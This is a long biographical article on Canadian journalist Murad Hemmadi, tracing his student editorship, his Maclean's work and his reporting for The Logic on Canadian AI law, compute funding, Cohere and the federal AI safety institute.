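# Murad Hemmadi's career in Canadian technology and policy journalism

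## Who is Murad Hemmadi, and how did he come to The Logic?

Murad Hemmadi is a Canadian journalist who covers artificial intelligence, semiconductors, quantum computing and other advanced technologies for The Logic, a business and technology newsroom. He joined in 2018 and spent six years in Ottawa reporting on federal business and innovation policy, which uses funding, procurement, tax and regulation to try to help companies develop and use new technology. In September 2024 he became the newsroom's first reporter dedicated to AI. According to his biography on The Logic's website, he had earlier covered politics and written a daily newsletter for Maclean's, a Canadian current affairs magazine.

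David Skok founded The Logic in 2018 after leaving the Toronto Star, where he had been associate editor and head of editorial strategy. The Logic is an independent, for-profit company whose early investors included the newspaper chain Postmedia. It has a paywall of about $300 a year, which Skok called risky in *Five years of The Logic*, a profile by his old university, Toronto Metropolitan. Skok has said he wants to reach "the right people" more than a large number of them, and The Logic (2024) lists the Government of Canada, Shopify, Amazon and the bank RBC among the organizations where people read it. That list is the company's own marketing, but it gives an idea of the audience Hemmadi writes for.

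### Editor of The Varsity

Hemmadi graduated from the University of Toronto (Roush, 2024). *Hemmadi moves to AI beat for The Logic*, a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, confirms his degree but doesn't give the subject or year. In 2012–13 he was editor-in-chief of The Varsity, a student newspaper that dates from 1880. Students ran it entirely, and some people called it the university's unofficial journalism school. It distributed 20,000 copies across three campuses every Monday of the school year. Its publisher, a non-profit independent of the university, got about 40% of its revenue from a small compulsory fee charged to undergraduates and the rest from advertising.

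The best-documented episode of his year as editor is a campaign to raise that levy by a dollar. Most of the detail comes from *The Varsity proposes $1 increase*, a report in The Medium, the student newspaper of the university's Mississauga campus. The Varsity took in about $400,000 in 2007–08 and about $200,000 four years later. Hemmadi said that advertising was shrinking and the levy wasn't making up the difference. The previous year's board of directors had suggested a referendum to the new board, and Hemmadi then led the campaign and argued for the increase in public.

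Hemmadi wanted the money partly to help the paper grow. He wanted more coverage of the Mississauga and Scarborough campuses, and the paper's new website, launched in January 2012, had videos, podcasts and infographics that cost money to produce. He also pointed out that the average student newspaper levy in Canada was $8.21 per full-time student, about three times what The Varsity charged. Matching it would take an increase of roughly $6, he said, and the paper did not want to burden students that heavily. He promised that if the $1 increase went through, The Varsity would not ask for more within five years.

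An extra dollar on the existing $2.72 levy was a 37% increase. If the levy supplied 40% of revenue, the increase was worth roughly $30,000 a year, only about a seventh of what the paper had lost since 2007–08.

Undergraduates on all three campuses approved the increase in an online referendum from 28 to 30 January 2013. It then went to the University Affairs Board, which approves compulsory student fees. The University of Toronto Governing Council's *Report Number 175 of the University Affairs Board* (2013), the minutes of the 30 April meeting, records that one member asked why the increase was so large. David Newman, acting director of the office responsible for student affairs, replied that students had approved it in the referendum and that the fee had not gone up for a number of years. The board approved the increase, starting that fall. The minutes don't include the referendum's vote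 count, so the size of Hemmadi's majority is unknown.

The reported amounts differ because the newspapers counted by the year and the university by the session, and a full-time student normally has two sessions a year. The campaign asked for an increase of $1 a year, to bring the levy to $3.72. The board approved an increase of 51 cents a session, to $1.87, which comes to an increase of $1.02 a year and a yearly fee of $3.74. The old fees match exactly, since $1.36 a session is $2.72 a year. The two-cent difference in the new fees may come from rounding, or from the yearly inflation adjustment that students had approved in a 2007 referendum and that was to continue alongside the $1 increase.

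Given that adjustment, The Medium was also wrong to put the effect of inflation since 2007 at three cents. The levy had risen by 22 cents, from $2.50 to $2.72, or about 1.7% a year. Newman's remark about years without an increase is true only if he meant increases beyond inflation.

On 1 April 2013, after the vote was won but before the board had given its approval, the outgoing editor-in-chief published a farewell letter in The Varsity. The text doesn't name its author, but The Medium had identified Hemmadi as editor-in-chief that winter, so the letter is his. It contains more of his thinking about journalism than anything else from his student years.

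The agency that sold national advertising for The Varsity was about to close. Hemmadi expected the loss to "hit us hard", although the levy and the paper's own advertising staff would offset some of it. He credited the paper's editors and board for the referendum result, and told students that their fees paid for salaries as well as for print and the website. At the time, several student societies were trying to divert their members' fees from the students' union, a dispute known on campus as defederation, and people were asking what student fees paid for. Hemmadi's answer for The Varsity was "news, entertainment, diversion, information, a voice".

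Hemmadi also defended print in the letter. During the campaign, some students had told the paper that an email newsletter would serve them better. Hemmadi agreed that certain stories belonged online, and pointed to festival coverage and a time-lapse video that had done well there. But he wrote that students still picked up a copy in a lobby on the way to class, and that print gave the paper's designers a chance to show their skills that the website did not. He added that print at The Varsity more than paid for itself. If true, that would settle the matter, and it is plausible for a paper that earned most of its income from advertising, but he gave no figures.

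He admitted that some of the paper's articles had caused offence and that some had fallen short of its own standards of accuracy and ethics. He was proudest of the news team's coverage of the defederation fight and the campus elections, and of students who had written about anxiety and homophobia in their own lives. He wanted the paper to drive change at the university as well as report on it.

He also wrote for the paper while he ran it. In an issue of The Varsity on the theme of dialogue, the editor of its arts magazine mentions an article by Hemmadi on the conversations that go into ghostwriting.

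### Rogers and Maclean's

After university, Hemmadi joined Rogers Communications, a telecommunications company that then also owned magazines, including Maclean's and Canadian Business. Roush says he was a senior editor there. Only me.sh's *Murad Hemmadi* mentions an earlier post as digital reporter, and this unsigned profile on a networking site deserves little weight because it cites no source and gives no dates.

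Hemmadi's time at Rogers is the least documented part of his career. Neither profile names the magazines or websites he worked on. Searches for his byline in Canadian Business and in PROFIT, a Rogers magazine for entrepreneurs, turned up nothing, so it is unclear whether he wrote for them, edited other people's work or did something else. The dates are also uncertain. He left The Varsity in the spring of 2013 and, counting back from his later jobs, joined Maclean's around the beginning of 2017, so his time at Rogers fell within a gap of less than four years. A stint on business magazines would help explain how a student editor came to specialize in companies and industrial policy.

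He spent about eighteen months at Maclean's, first as an assistant editor and then as an associate editor. His main regular task seems to have been writing the daily newsletter. Maclean's had a newsletter called Politics Insider, which may be the successor to the one he wrote, but nothing ties his name to it. *Tom Green is here to save the Chateau Laurier*, an edition published after he left, is a brisk, jokey digest of Ottawa news.

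His Maclean's author page lists three signed pieces: an interview with a footballer, an essay on historical memory and a comment on a politician's travel plans.

In *Alphonso Davies on life as Canada's next great soccer star*, Hemmadi interviewed Davies, then 17, who had just agreed to move from the Vancouver Whitecaps to Bayern Munich for $13.5 million, a record fee for a player leaving Major League Soccer. Hemmadi began with a short account of how Davies was born in a refugee camp in Ghana, moved to Canada with his family when he was five and eventually settled in Edmonton, and then let him talk. Davies was pleased that some of the fee would go into youth soccer, was trying to finish school before he left, and did not know whether he was a symbol of anything. Hemmadi evidently liked Davies but otherwise kept his own opinions out of the piece.

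Hemmadi's essay, *What fights about erasing history are really about*, is by contrast an argument throughout. In August 2018 the city of Victoria removed a statue of Sir John A. Macdonald, Canada's first prime minister, from the steps of its city hall. The mayor, Lisa Helps, described this as a step towards reconciliation with Indigenous peoples. Jason Kenney, who led Alberta's main conservative party, called it "historical vandalism". Hemmadi sided with the mayor, basing his argument on a general theory of what societies remember.

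The theory starts from a canon, by which he meant the facts, ideas and stories that a society holds in common. Without one, he reasoned, people cannot argue usefully because they have no shared premises. They cannot make laws either, because if a society had never accepted that murder is wrong, somebody would have to prove it again after every killing. People who benefit from the institutions built on the canon have an interest in keeping it unchanged, while people whose experience it omits wear themselves out proving the same things repeatedly. Macdonald's place in the Canadian canon rested on his part in founding the country. Until recently, the canon left out his government's starving of Indigenous peoples to take their land, its groundwork for the residential schools that served a policy of forced assimilation, and the head tax it imposed on Chinese immigrants. Hemmadi argued that opponents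 of the statues wanted to add those facts to the canon, and that calling this "erasure" got it backwards.

Much of Hemmadi's argument depends on a distinction between history and commemoration. He wrote that a person can have a place in the history books without anybody endorsing what they did, but a statue is there to honour someone, so taking it down withdraws the honour without changing the history. Some defenders said that Macdonald was moderate by the standards of his time. Hemmadi objected that this compares him only with other powerful men and ignores what the people his government starved thought of him. Others proposed honouring new figures without removing the old ones, for instance by putting them on the other side of a banknote. He pointed out that this could put Viola Desmond, a Black woman jailed in 1946 for breaking a theatre's segregation rules, on the same bill as Wilfrid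 Laurier, who as prime minister signed an order banning Black immigrants. He also doubted that explanatory plaques could compete with a statue for attention.

The weakest part of his argument is the claim that removing a monument enlarges public memory. He suggested that with William Lyon Mackenzie King off the currency, Canadians might have more room to remember the internment of Japanese Canadians under King's government, but they might simply think about King less. The only support Hemmadi offered was a remark by Helps that the removal in Victoria was giving people a chance to talk about neglected history. He did say that his argument was moral and not pragmatic, so the essay does not depend on this point.

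The third piece brought him closer to the federal politics he later covered. Andrew Scheer, then leader of the opposition Conservatives, had announced a nine-day visit to India for October 2018. According to Firstpost's *Canada's Opposition leader Andrew Scheer may visit India*, Scheer said he would "repair and strengthen" relations after a state visit by Prime Minister Justin Trudeau that he called disastrous. In a summary on *Narendra Modi*, the Maclean's index page for articles about India's prime minister, Hemmadi wrote that there did not seem to be much for Scheer to do in India, and that readers should expect more photo opportunities, "only this time in a suit". *Roundup* (2018), on the politics blog Routine Proceedings, also criticized the trip, on the grounds that an opposition leader has no authority to repair anything between two governments.

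### The move in 2018

These last two articles help to date his change of jobs. They show that Hemmadi was still publishing in Maclean's in the second half of August 2018, which complicates the official account. The essay on Macdonald carries a photograph taken on 17 August, so it cannot have appeared before then, and the blog post on Scheer's trip dates from 22 August, which puts Hemmadi's comment at about the same time. In a September 2024 message to staff, published by The Logic, managing editor Jordan Timm wrote that Hemmadi had joined "at its launch six years ago". Roush also gives 2018 as the year he arrived.

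He most likely moved at the end of that month or in September, with "at its launch" meaning the newsroom's first months rather than its first day. That fits the six years that Timm counted back from September 2024. He may also have left Maclean's earlier, and the articles it ran after that may have been ones he had already finished or wrote as a freelancer. The date of his first article for The Logic would narrow this down.

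## What did he cover for The Logic between 2018 and 2024?

An Ottawa correspondent for a business newsroom covers the federal government for readers who run companies or invest in them. The job involves reading bills and budgets, watching parliamentary committees, talking to lobby groups, and finding out what departments are planning while companies still have time to respond. Much of Hemmadi's AI coverage dealt with Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) and its minister, François-Philippe Champagne.

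Timm's message in The Logic says Hemmadi covered business and innovation policy, trade and "an assortment of other files", from the e-commerce company Shopify to immigration. Its headline implies that he was in Ottawa from the start, while Roush says only that he had been based there. Several of Hemmadi's 2023 articles carry an Ottawa dateline, but the claim that he was already there in 2018 depends on the headline, and the account of his trade and immigration coverage depends on Timm's summary.

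### The AI bill

AI came into his policy reporting partly through privacy law. In June 2022 Champagne introduced Bill C-27, the Liberal government's second attempt to replace an approximately twenty-year-old privacy law for companies. The bill also contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have set rules for "high-impact" AI systems and banned uses that could cause serious harm. The bill lapsed in January 2025 without passing.

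Hemmadi's 4 November briefing, *Champagne calls for Parliament to move forward with privacy legislation* (2022), treated the bill's AI provisions as secondary. It has one paragraph of news and one of context. Lawyers and digital-rights advocates had complained that the government proposed AIDA without specific consultations and left too much to regulations it had yet to write. Champagne replied that "we consulted widely". Hemmadi misdated the bill to July, but his later articles give the right month.

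OpenAI released ChatGPT 26 days after that briefing, and the AI half of the bill became a separate story. In *Ottawa shares thinking on new AI rules*, a briefing of 14 March 2023, he reported that ISED would consult before writing the regulations and did not expect them to take effect before 2025. He also interviewed Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models. The Logic's *The people to watch in Canadian AI* links to the interview.

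Gomez was one of the critics in *Businesses warn Ottawa’s proposal for AI rules are too vague* (12 April 2023). The bill did not define the high-impact systems it would regulate, and Gomez said he had "no idea" whether it would apply to Cohere. He feared the penalties would scare off investors. Sarah Goldfeder of General Motors pointed out that emergency braking might fall under the bill's definitions, although motor vehicle law already covered it. The Business Council of Canada, which represents the chief executives of large corporations, wanted MPs to split the bill, pass the privacy part quickly and take longer over AI.

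The article's one defender of the bill was Philip Dawson of the startup Armilla AI. He argued that AI changes too fast for detailed legislation, and that the European Union was already having to adapt its more prescriptive AI Act for generative tools. The argument is reasonable, but Hemmadi also told readers that Dawson had been a senior adviser on AI policy at ISED until the month before Champagne introduced the bill.

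In late summer, Hemmadi reported in *Tech lobby group says Ottawa’s AI regulation needs to come faster* that the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for more than 150 fast-growing companies, wanted the regulations in 12 months instead of 24.

Academics and rights groups had different objections, which Hemmadi reported on 30 October 2023 in *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*. AIDA covered harm to individuals, but an AI system can hurt a community even when no one can show how it hurt a particular person. Christelle Tessono, a researcher at the University of Toronto, also objected that the commissioner enforcing the law would answer to the innovation minister, whose job included promoting the AI industry. A senior official, speaking anonymously, replied that the commissioners of competition and patents had similar ties to the department. This shows that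 the arrangement was normal but doesn't address the conflict of interest. Two McGill University researchers wanted the government to start again.

The two articles give different maximum fines. In April Hemmadi wrote $25 million or 5% of revenue, and in October $10 million or 3%. The bill set the higher maximum for its criminal offences and the lower one for breaches of its regulatory requirements, but neither article explained this.

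Champagne had promised amendments to AIDA in September, and he followed up with a letter to the House of Commons industry committee on 28 November (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023). Hemmadi summarized the changes three days later in *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms into proposed AI law* (2023). The government proposed seven classes of high-impact system, including tools that police use, tools that inform hiring and health-care decisions, and algorithms that rank or moderate social media posts. Developers of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT would have to assess the risks before launch and try to make AI-generated content identifiable.

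Some of this answered the critics he had quoted. Companies got a list of what the law covered and a clearer division between those who make AI systems and those who use them. The rights groups got less, because Cabinet could consider collective harm when adding to the list but the definition of harm stayed the same.

### The voluntary code

The government also wanted safeguards in place before any law took effect. In *Ottawa developing voluntary guardrails for safety, transparency in generative AI* (2023), an exclusive published on 12 August, Hemmadi reported that ISED was consulting on a voluntary code for companies that build or use generative AI. He relied on a document sent to participants by officials and obtained by The Logic. It listed 13 possible commitments, including watermarking what the companies' tools produced and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave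 to find its flaws. He compared these with eight measures that seven American companies had accepted in July, and noted that a few of the American measures went further, such as independent testing before launch.

Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa professor, had already tweeted about the consultation, and it was listed in the federal consultations database. Hemmadi's reporting added the contents of the document. On 14 August he followed up with *Amazon, Google, Microsoft welcome Ottawa’s work on voluntary code for generative AI* (2023).

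The code took effect on 27 September, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI* (2023). Hemmadi covered the launch from Montreal in *Cohere, Coveo, Ada sign on to Ottawa’s voluntary code for generative AI*. The commitments included red-teaming and watermarking, so the August document had been a good indication of the final code.

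He interviewed the minister the same day for *Champagne on Canada’s role in global AI policymaking, and Shopify CEO’s snub* (2023). Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, had tweeted that morning that he would not support the code. Champagne had not seen the tweet, so Hemmadi read it to him. Champagne said he liked Lütke, but his own job was "to protect the public interest". He added that signing was voluntary.

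Hemmadi also asked about a separate code that Canada was working on with the United States and the European Union. When Champagne began a sentence with "if we come up with something", Hemmadi questioned the "if". Champagne said that talks were going on and that Canada had not wanted to wait for them. He had been much more definite in June, when he announced the joint project.

### Canada's AI Advantage

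Hemmadi published at least eleven articles about AI between 12 August and 7 December 2023. Four belonged to The Logic's thirteen-part series *Canada’s AI Advantage*. Timm called it the Superintelligence series, after the book that later collected it.

In *Letter from the editor* (2023), Skok introduced the series on 20 November as the most ambitious in the newsroom's history. Canadian researchers had done much of the early work on the neural networks behind modern AI, and he asked whether the country would profit from that lead or squander it, as it had others. In a newsroom survey of subscribers, some 80% said AI had the potential to harm society, and nearly two-thirds thought Canada could keep its lead.

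Hemmadi wrote the first, second, eighth and last parts. Colleagues wrote at least five others. David Reevely and Aleksandra Sagan covered drug discovery in *How AI gave Canada an early lead in finding new medicines* (2023). Jesse Snyder wrote about the slow adoption of AI by Canadian companies, Claire Brownell about the movement warning of its dangers, Catherine McIntyre about researchers leaving the country and Kevin Carmichael about the politics. The authorship of the remaining four, on trade unions, a biodiversity project, defence and Taiwan, is unconfirmed, so Hemmadi may have written some of those too.

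His opening part, *Canada helped lay the foundations for today’s AI boom* (2023), is largely about people who left. In 2009 students of Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built a speech recognition model that beat anything the industry had. Hinton offered to have one of them, Navdeep Jaitly, spend a summer showing the maker of the BlackBerry how to use it. The company declined, Jaitly went to Google, and Google put the technology into its Android phones. Hinton thinks there might still be BlackBerrys if the company had accepted. Hemmadi called such what-ifs "the stuff of speculative fiction", and he was right to be wary, since better dictation would have been a small advantage against the iPhone.

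The second part, *Rogue to vogue* (2023), explains how the research survived in Canada when most computer scientists had given up on it. In 2004 CIFAR, a government-backed research organization, committed $2.5 million over five years to a program Hinton had proposed. The program's summer schools began with about fifteen people in a conference room. In 2012 Hinton and two students won a contest for classifying photographs, and Google soon hired all three by buying their company, reportedly for US$44 million.

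Hemmadi made one mistake in his account of the technology when he wrote that deep-learning models don't need labelled images. Some don't, but the network that won the 2012 contest learned from more than a million labelled photographs. It didn't need a programmer to choose features in advance, such as whiskers or pointed ears.

His reporting on companies was better. Element AI, a Montreal startup that set out to build a general platform for AI, raised US$257 million and sold itself to an American firm in 2020 for US$228 million. Philippe Beaudoin, one of its founders, told Hemmadi that the company had been "a bit too early". Louis Têtu, who runs the Quebec software company Coveo, had earlier complained to The Logic that Element drove up wages for everyone else by hiring so many researchers. Hemmadi didn't choose between these accounts, but he reported that the company was slow to release products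 and relied at first on one-off consulting work.

Hemmadi's third contribution, *‘To compete, you must compute’* (2023), is closest to his usual work on innovation policy. It covers "compute", the industry's word for the processing power needed to train and run AI models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that several AI startups were spending as much as four-fifths of their funding on it. American cloud companies had data centres in Canada and offered credits to startups and researchers, but Elissa Strome of CIFAR said that academics could not do generative AI on OpenAI's scale. She thought this mattered because independent researchers help to check that the technology is safe.

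The line in the headline came from Dan Desjardins, whose company, Distributive, sells software for sharing spare computing power. He wanted Canada to build its own capacity and, as Hemmadi disclosed, belonged to a consortium trying to sell the federal government a program to do so. Champagne said the government was working on the problem but announced nothing.

### Bletchley Park

Hemmadi travelled to Bletchley Park to report on the British government's AI Safety Summit, held there on 1 and 2 November 2023. His account forms much of the last part of the series, *Brave steps, new world* (2023), published on 7 December. He opened with the seating plan, which put Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had become one of the best-known people warning about AI, next to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

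Governments at the summit pledged to cooperate on AI safety, and eight leading companies agreed to let the new British and American safety institutes test their models before release. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, called it "a real triumph". Billy Perrigo's *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Time, 2023) gave a less enthusiastic account of the testing agreement, which was light on detail.

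Hemmadi was mostly interested in how much influence Canada had. Champagne told him that "when Canada speaks on AI, people definitely listen", and pointed to Sunak's choice of Bengio to lead a report on the science of advanced AI. Canada's voluntary code included commitments for organizations that use AI as well as for those that build it, and so did a code that the G7 countries published a month later. An anonymous source familiar with the government's approach said that Canada had pushed for this. Hemmadi attributed the claim to the source, who was the only one to connect the overlap to Canadian lobbying.

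He also quoted people who were less impressed, including Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a New York think tank. She wanted binding national laws, and warned that governments might agree on vague international principles and then "go home and think they've done their job". Gomez said many participants had resisted "doomsday scenarios" in favour of more immediate risks. He praised Bengio as a scientist but hoped Bengio would become less inclined to such scenarios.

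Hemmadi gave more of his own opinion here than in his news stories. "So far, we're doing fine," he wrote, then said Canada was doing better than fine for a country with middling economic and political weight. But he thought past research would not be enough, and that Canada still had to keep more of its leading researchers and get the technology into more companies.

In February 2024, Sutherland House published the series as *Superintelligence: Is Canada Ready for AI?* Skok (2024) announced it as The Logic's first book in *Letter from the editor*. That September, Timm wrote that AI had "increasingly become the focus" of Hemmadi's work since ChatGPT. Timm also said that the newsroom had not expected him to apply when it drafted the posting for the AI job.

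## What has he covered since becoming The Logic's AI reporter?

Timm announced Hemmadi's new job on 9 September 2024. Roush reported that Hemmadi would cover AI and "linked technologies", including the companies building businesses on them, their investors, the policies that promote and regulate the technology, and its effects on people and economies. The linked technologies include the semiconductors and quantum computing named in his staff biography.

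Timm wrote in The Logic that Hemmadi would stay in his old role while the newsroom hired another Ottawa reporter, then move to Toronto later in the year. He probably moved between mid-November and early December, because his 12 November story has an Ottawa dateline and his 5 December story has a Toronto one. A dateline only shows where a reporter filed from, but three later stories also have Toronto datelines.

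### What he publishes in a typical fortnight

The table uses a sample of 30 articles from his author archive at The Logic, taken from three ten-article pages from different points in 2025 and 2026. An article counts as on the beat if its headline or summary is mainly about AI, data centres, chips or quantum computing, or about a company or institute that specializes in one of them.

| Period | Briefings | Longer pieces | On the beat |
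|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August to 5 September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 7 of 10 |
| 3 to 13 November 2025 | 4 | 6 | 5 of 10 |
| 15 to 25 June 2026 | 8 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Total | 19 | 11 | 20 of 30 |

Two of the November items were borderline: a briefing on Beacon Software, which buys small software companies, and a summary of The Logic's annual conference that Hemmadi wrote with five colleagues. Counting both would bring the total to 22.

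Seven of the ten items outside his AI beat are briefings, on subjects including steelmakers, car-parts plants and the basketball player Shai Gilgeous-Alexander's move from Converse to Nike. This suggests that reporters at The Logic divide up the day's short news regardless of specialty. The other three are longer pieces that he wrote with colleagues. All seven of the longer pieces he wrote alone were on the AI beat.

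Of the 20 items on the beat, nine are about companies or research institutes, seven about government policy, two about investments and two about how businesses use AI. None of the headlines is about workers or the general public, so he gave the least attention to the "effects on people" part of his brief.

These three pages cover 32 days out of more than two years and are not a random sample. Big news shaped two of the pages, a federal budget in November and American export controls on AI in June. The three together still give a fair idea of his workload, which was slightly more than one item per working day.

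### Public money for computing power

In December 2024, the federal government released the plan for computing power that Champagne had still been working on in 2023, and Hemmadi covered it in *Canada to spend hundreds of millions to build new AI supercomputer* (2024). Half of the plan's $2 billion would go to public infrastructure, including a supercomputer that a private firm would build and run. Another $700 million would help pay for commercial data centres if the operators reserved capacity for Canadian companies at reasonable prices. The remaining $300 million would subsidize companies' computing bills.

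Hemmadi compared the plan with what the industry had lobbied for. AI startups wanted as much of the money as possible to go to immediate subsidies, since they were already paying for computing power. They got the smallest share, and it would not be available until the following spring. Canadian makers of chips and other components had wanted the government to require subsidized cloud companies to buy from domestic hardware firms or help with their research. Hemmadi did not say whether the government had accepted this demand.

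Data centres also need a lot of electricity, which is largely a provincial matter in Canada. Alberta had courted developers by advertising its natural gas and deregulated power market. In August 2025, it announced a 2% levy on the computer hardware in grid-connected data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Hemmadi reported the industry's reactions in *Data centre firms want clarity on Alberta’s ‘surprise’ AI infrastructure levy* (2025).

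His main source was Todd Coleman, chief executive of eStruxture, which was building a 90-megawatt data centre in Calgary, large enough to fall under the levy. eStruxture rents space and power to clients who install their own machines, so the clients would have to pay the levy. Coleman thought this could reduce demand for space in Alberta. Data centres with their own power plants could avoid the levy by staying off the grid, but Coleman said most still needed a connection, if only as a backup.

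The provincial government said the levy had come out of a six-week consultation with industry, but Coleman called it "a surprise". He also told Hemmadi that his company was not changing its plans, which weakens the claim that the levy would drive investment away. Hemmadi's other interviewees were from companies too. He quoted the finance minister, Nate Horner, on getting Albertans "a fair deal", and noted that demand for power far exceeded supply, but he included no independent economist or consumer group. The article explains developers' objections well but gives readers little help in judging whether the levy was justified.

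Two months later he covered federal funding again in *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre deals* (2025). Mark Carney had replaced Trudeau as prime minister and appointed Evan Solomon as minister for AI. The budget let Solomon negotiate with data-centre developers and allowed the $45-billion Canada Infrastructure Bank to invest in their projects, but it gave Solomon no new capital to offer. Hemmadi reported that in December 2024 the Trudeau government had promised $15 billion in loans and investments for data centres, but that the program had never launched.

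A senior official, speaking anonymously, told Hemmadi that Solomon could instead offer to guarantee a project's revenue or sign an "offtake agreement", a promise that the government would buy a certain amount of computing power for its own use. Either could make it easier for a developer to borrow. Solomon had said at The Logic's conference the day before that the government would help build the data centres it needed for sensitive data but was "not here to necessarily support a huge industry".

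The reporting doesn't quite support the article's summary, which attributes the lack of funding to fears of an AI bubble. Solomon said the government had to be as careful as any other investor "if the music stops for a while", but nobody in the article said this was why the budget contained no new capital. A shortage of money would also explain it. Hemmadi was also imprecise about one statistic. He wrote that spending on equipment and software for data centres drove 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, but that figure, an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, covers all investment in information-processing equipment and software, including ordinary office computers.

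Carney had ordered federal departments to look for Canadian suppliers first when buying steel and lumber for large projects. On 10 November, in *Buy Canadian rules will extend to tech and AI infrastructure, Solomon says* (2025), Hemmadi reported Solomon saying that the rule would "apply eventually to digital infrastructure", a step towards what the hardware firms had wanted a year earlier. Solomon was also considering requiring companies to buy Canadian AI and technology products with the federal money they receive.

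Hemmadi gave two reasons to doubt that this would be easy. The innovation department had estimated that moving its own computing off Amazon's cloud would take up to three years, and it considered other cloud giants the likely alternatives. The government had also shrunk its last program for buying from innovative companies after departments repeatedly spent less than they were supposed to.

He could also cite a precedent from another industry. Industry minister Mélanie Joly had told The Logic in September that she had made Canadian steel and aluminium a condition of federal support for Volkswagen's battery plant in Ontario. She probably said this in an interview about electric-vehicle batteries that Hemmadi wrote up with Anita Balakrishnan. That article is one of the three longer pieces he co-wrote outside his beat.

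### Cohere and "sovereign" AI

Cohere appears in three of the 30 headlines, more than any other company. The most important of the three was an exclusive, *Cohere president Martin Kon steps aside in leadership shuffle* (2025). Kon had joined from YouTube in 2023 and was responsible for revenue and fundraising. He was leaving the presidency weeks after Cohere raised US$500 million at a valuation of US$6.8 billion, but would stay on the board and become an adviser.

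A Cohere spokesperson told Hemmadi that Kon had decided to step away after leading three large fundraising rounds. Anonymous sources told him that the company had discussed Kon's possible departure with its investors. Both accounts can be true, but neither shows who first raised the idea, and Hemmadi did not speculate about it.

BetaKit's *Cohere president Martin Kon stepping down, remains “key member” of the team* credited The Logic with breaking the news. BetaKit covers Canadian startups and competes with The Logic on this beat. Hemmadi's article had credited BetaKit with the news that Cohere had promoted its chief scientist, Phil Blunsom, to chief technology officer.

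Much of his coverage of Cohere in 2026 was about "sovereign AI", which Canadian companies selling it generally define as technology that runs in Canada and always remains under Canadian control. The idea gained appeal on 12 June, when the American AI company Anthropic said that the Trump administration had barred foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a short briefing on 15 June, *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance* (2026), Hemmadi reported that Carney had responded by calling for "redundancy" and "diversification" in the AI that countries use for critical systems. He also explained the controls and quoted Gomez, who called them a "massive wake-up call".

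Cohere stood to gain from this argument because it was selling an alternative to American models. Hemmadi kept some distance by writing that the company "claimed" to offer customers more choice and control. But he left out that Anthropic had taken both models offline to comply with the order, as Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reported. A reader who saw only Hemmadi's briefing could have concluded that Americans were still using them.

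Three days later he looked at one of the alternatives in *Cohere turns to Bell’s AI alliance for more Canadian compute capacity* (2026). Bell, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, leads a group of firms that sell Canadian-controlled AI. Under the new deal, governments and businesses would use Cohere's tools in an expanded Bell data centre in Merritt, British Columbia. Hypertec, a Montreal firm, would supply the hardware, and Buzz HPC, a division of a Vancouver company, would run the cloud service. Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, called the result "fully sovereign".

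Hemmadi pointed out that the chips would come from Nvidia, an American company. He also reported that CoreWeave, another American company, was a tenant in Bell's new 300-megawatt data centre in Saskatchewan, and that Cohere was spending $240 million of federal money on processing power from a CoreWeave data centre in Ontario. The Merritt expansion would be about the size of the existing site, which draws 6.5 megawatts. Hemmadi gave both figures without comparing them, but 6.5 megawatts is roughly 2% of the Saskatchewan project's capacity, so the deal was a small step away from American suppliers.

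### AI safety

His fullest known story on AI safety since the appointment is *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*, published on 12 November 2024. It covers the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body set up to test AI models and study their risks. Champagne had first mentioned his interest in such an institute to The Logic at Bletchley Park, and Hemmadi had written about that interview and about the April 2024 budget, which set aside $50 million for the institute.

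The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) presented the launch as concrete action against dangers such as disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference. Hemmadi learned from a senior official, who spoke anonymously, that the government had not yet decided which risks the institute would test for, or whether it would try to examine models before companies released them.

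The second question mattered because, as Hemmadi reported, the British institute had struggled to get access to the models that companies had promised at Bletchley Park to let it test. The American institute had reached an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic only that August. Canada planned to work with both countries, but Hemmadi reported no Canadian testing agreement at the outset.

His interviewees disagreed mildly about what CAISI should look for. Melika Carroll of Cohere wanted it to concentrate on "real-world risk" and on customer concerns such as privacy, security and bias. She said testing takes startups time and money, so they would be more willing to take part if the results helped them sell their products. She also wanted governments to recognize one another's tests. Strome, whose organization, CIFAR, was to receive $27 million to run the research program, said bias and disinformation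 were urgent but CAISI "can't ignore" existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

Bengio welcomed the institute too. Everyone Hemmadi quoted had a stake in it, since Bengio was advising the government and Cohere might have to submit its models for testing. Hemmadi mentioned these connections, but he didn't quote anyone who thought the institute was a mistake or that $50 million was too little.

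Safety makes up a small part of his recent work. None of the 30 headlines in the sample mentions CAISI or is mainly about the dangers of AI. The closest, listed by The Logic in June 2026, is a briefing on G7 leaders and technology executives seeking common AI standards. Headlines can miss passages within an article, though, and Hemmadi's supercomputer story briefly mentioned safety testing. He also isn't the only writer at The Logic who covers safety. Martin Patriquin wrote its July 2026 feature on LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026).

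On 14 October 2026, The Logic published Hemmadi's *Tech firms want AI models to create better versions of themselves*. The article is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models would design their own successors with little or no human help. Many researchers consider this one of the main ways people could lose control of AI, but the article's headline and summary describe it as a goal of the companies and don't mention a danger.

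### His position in late 2026

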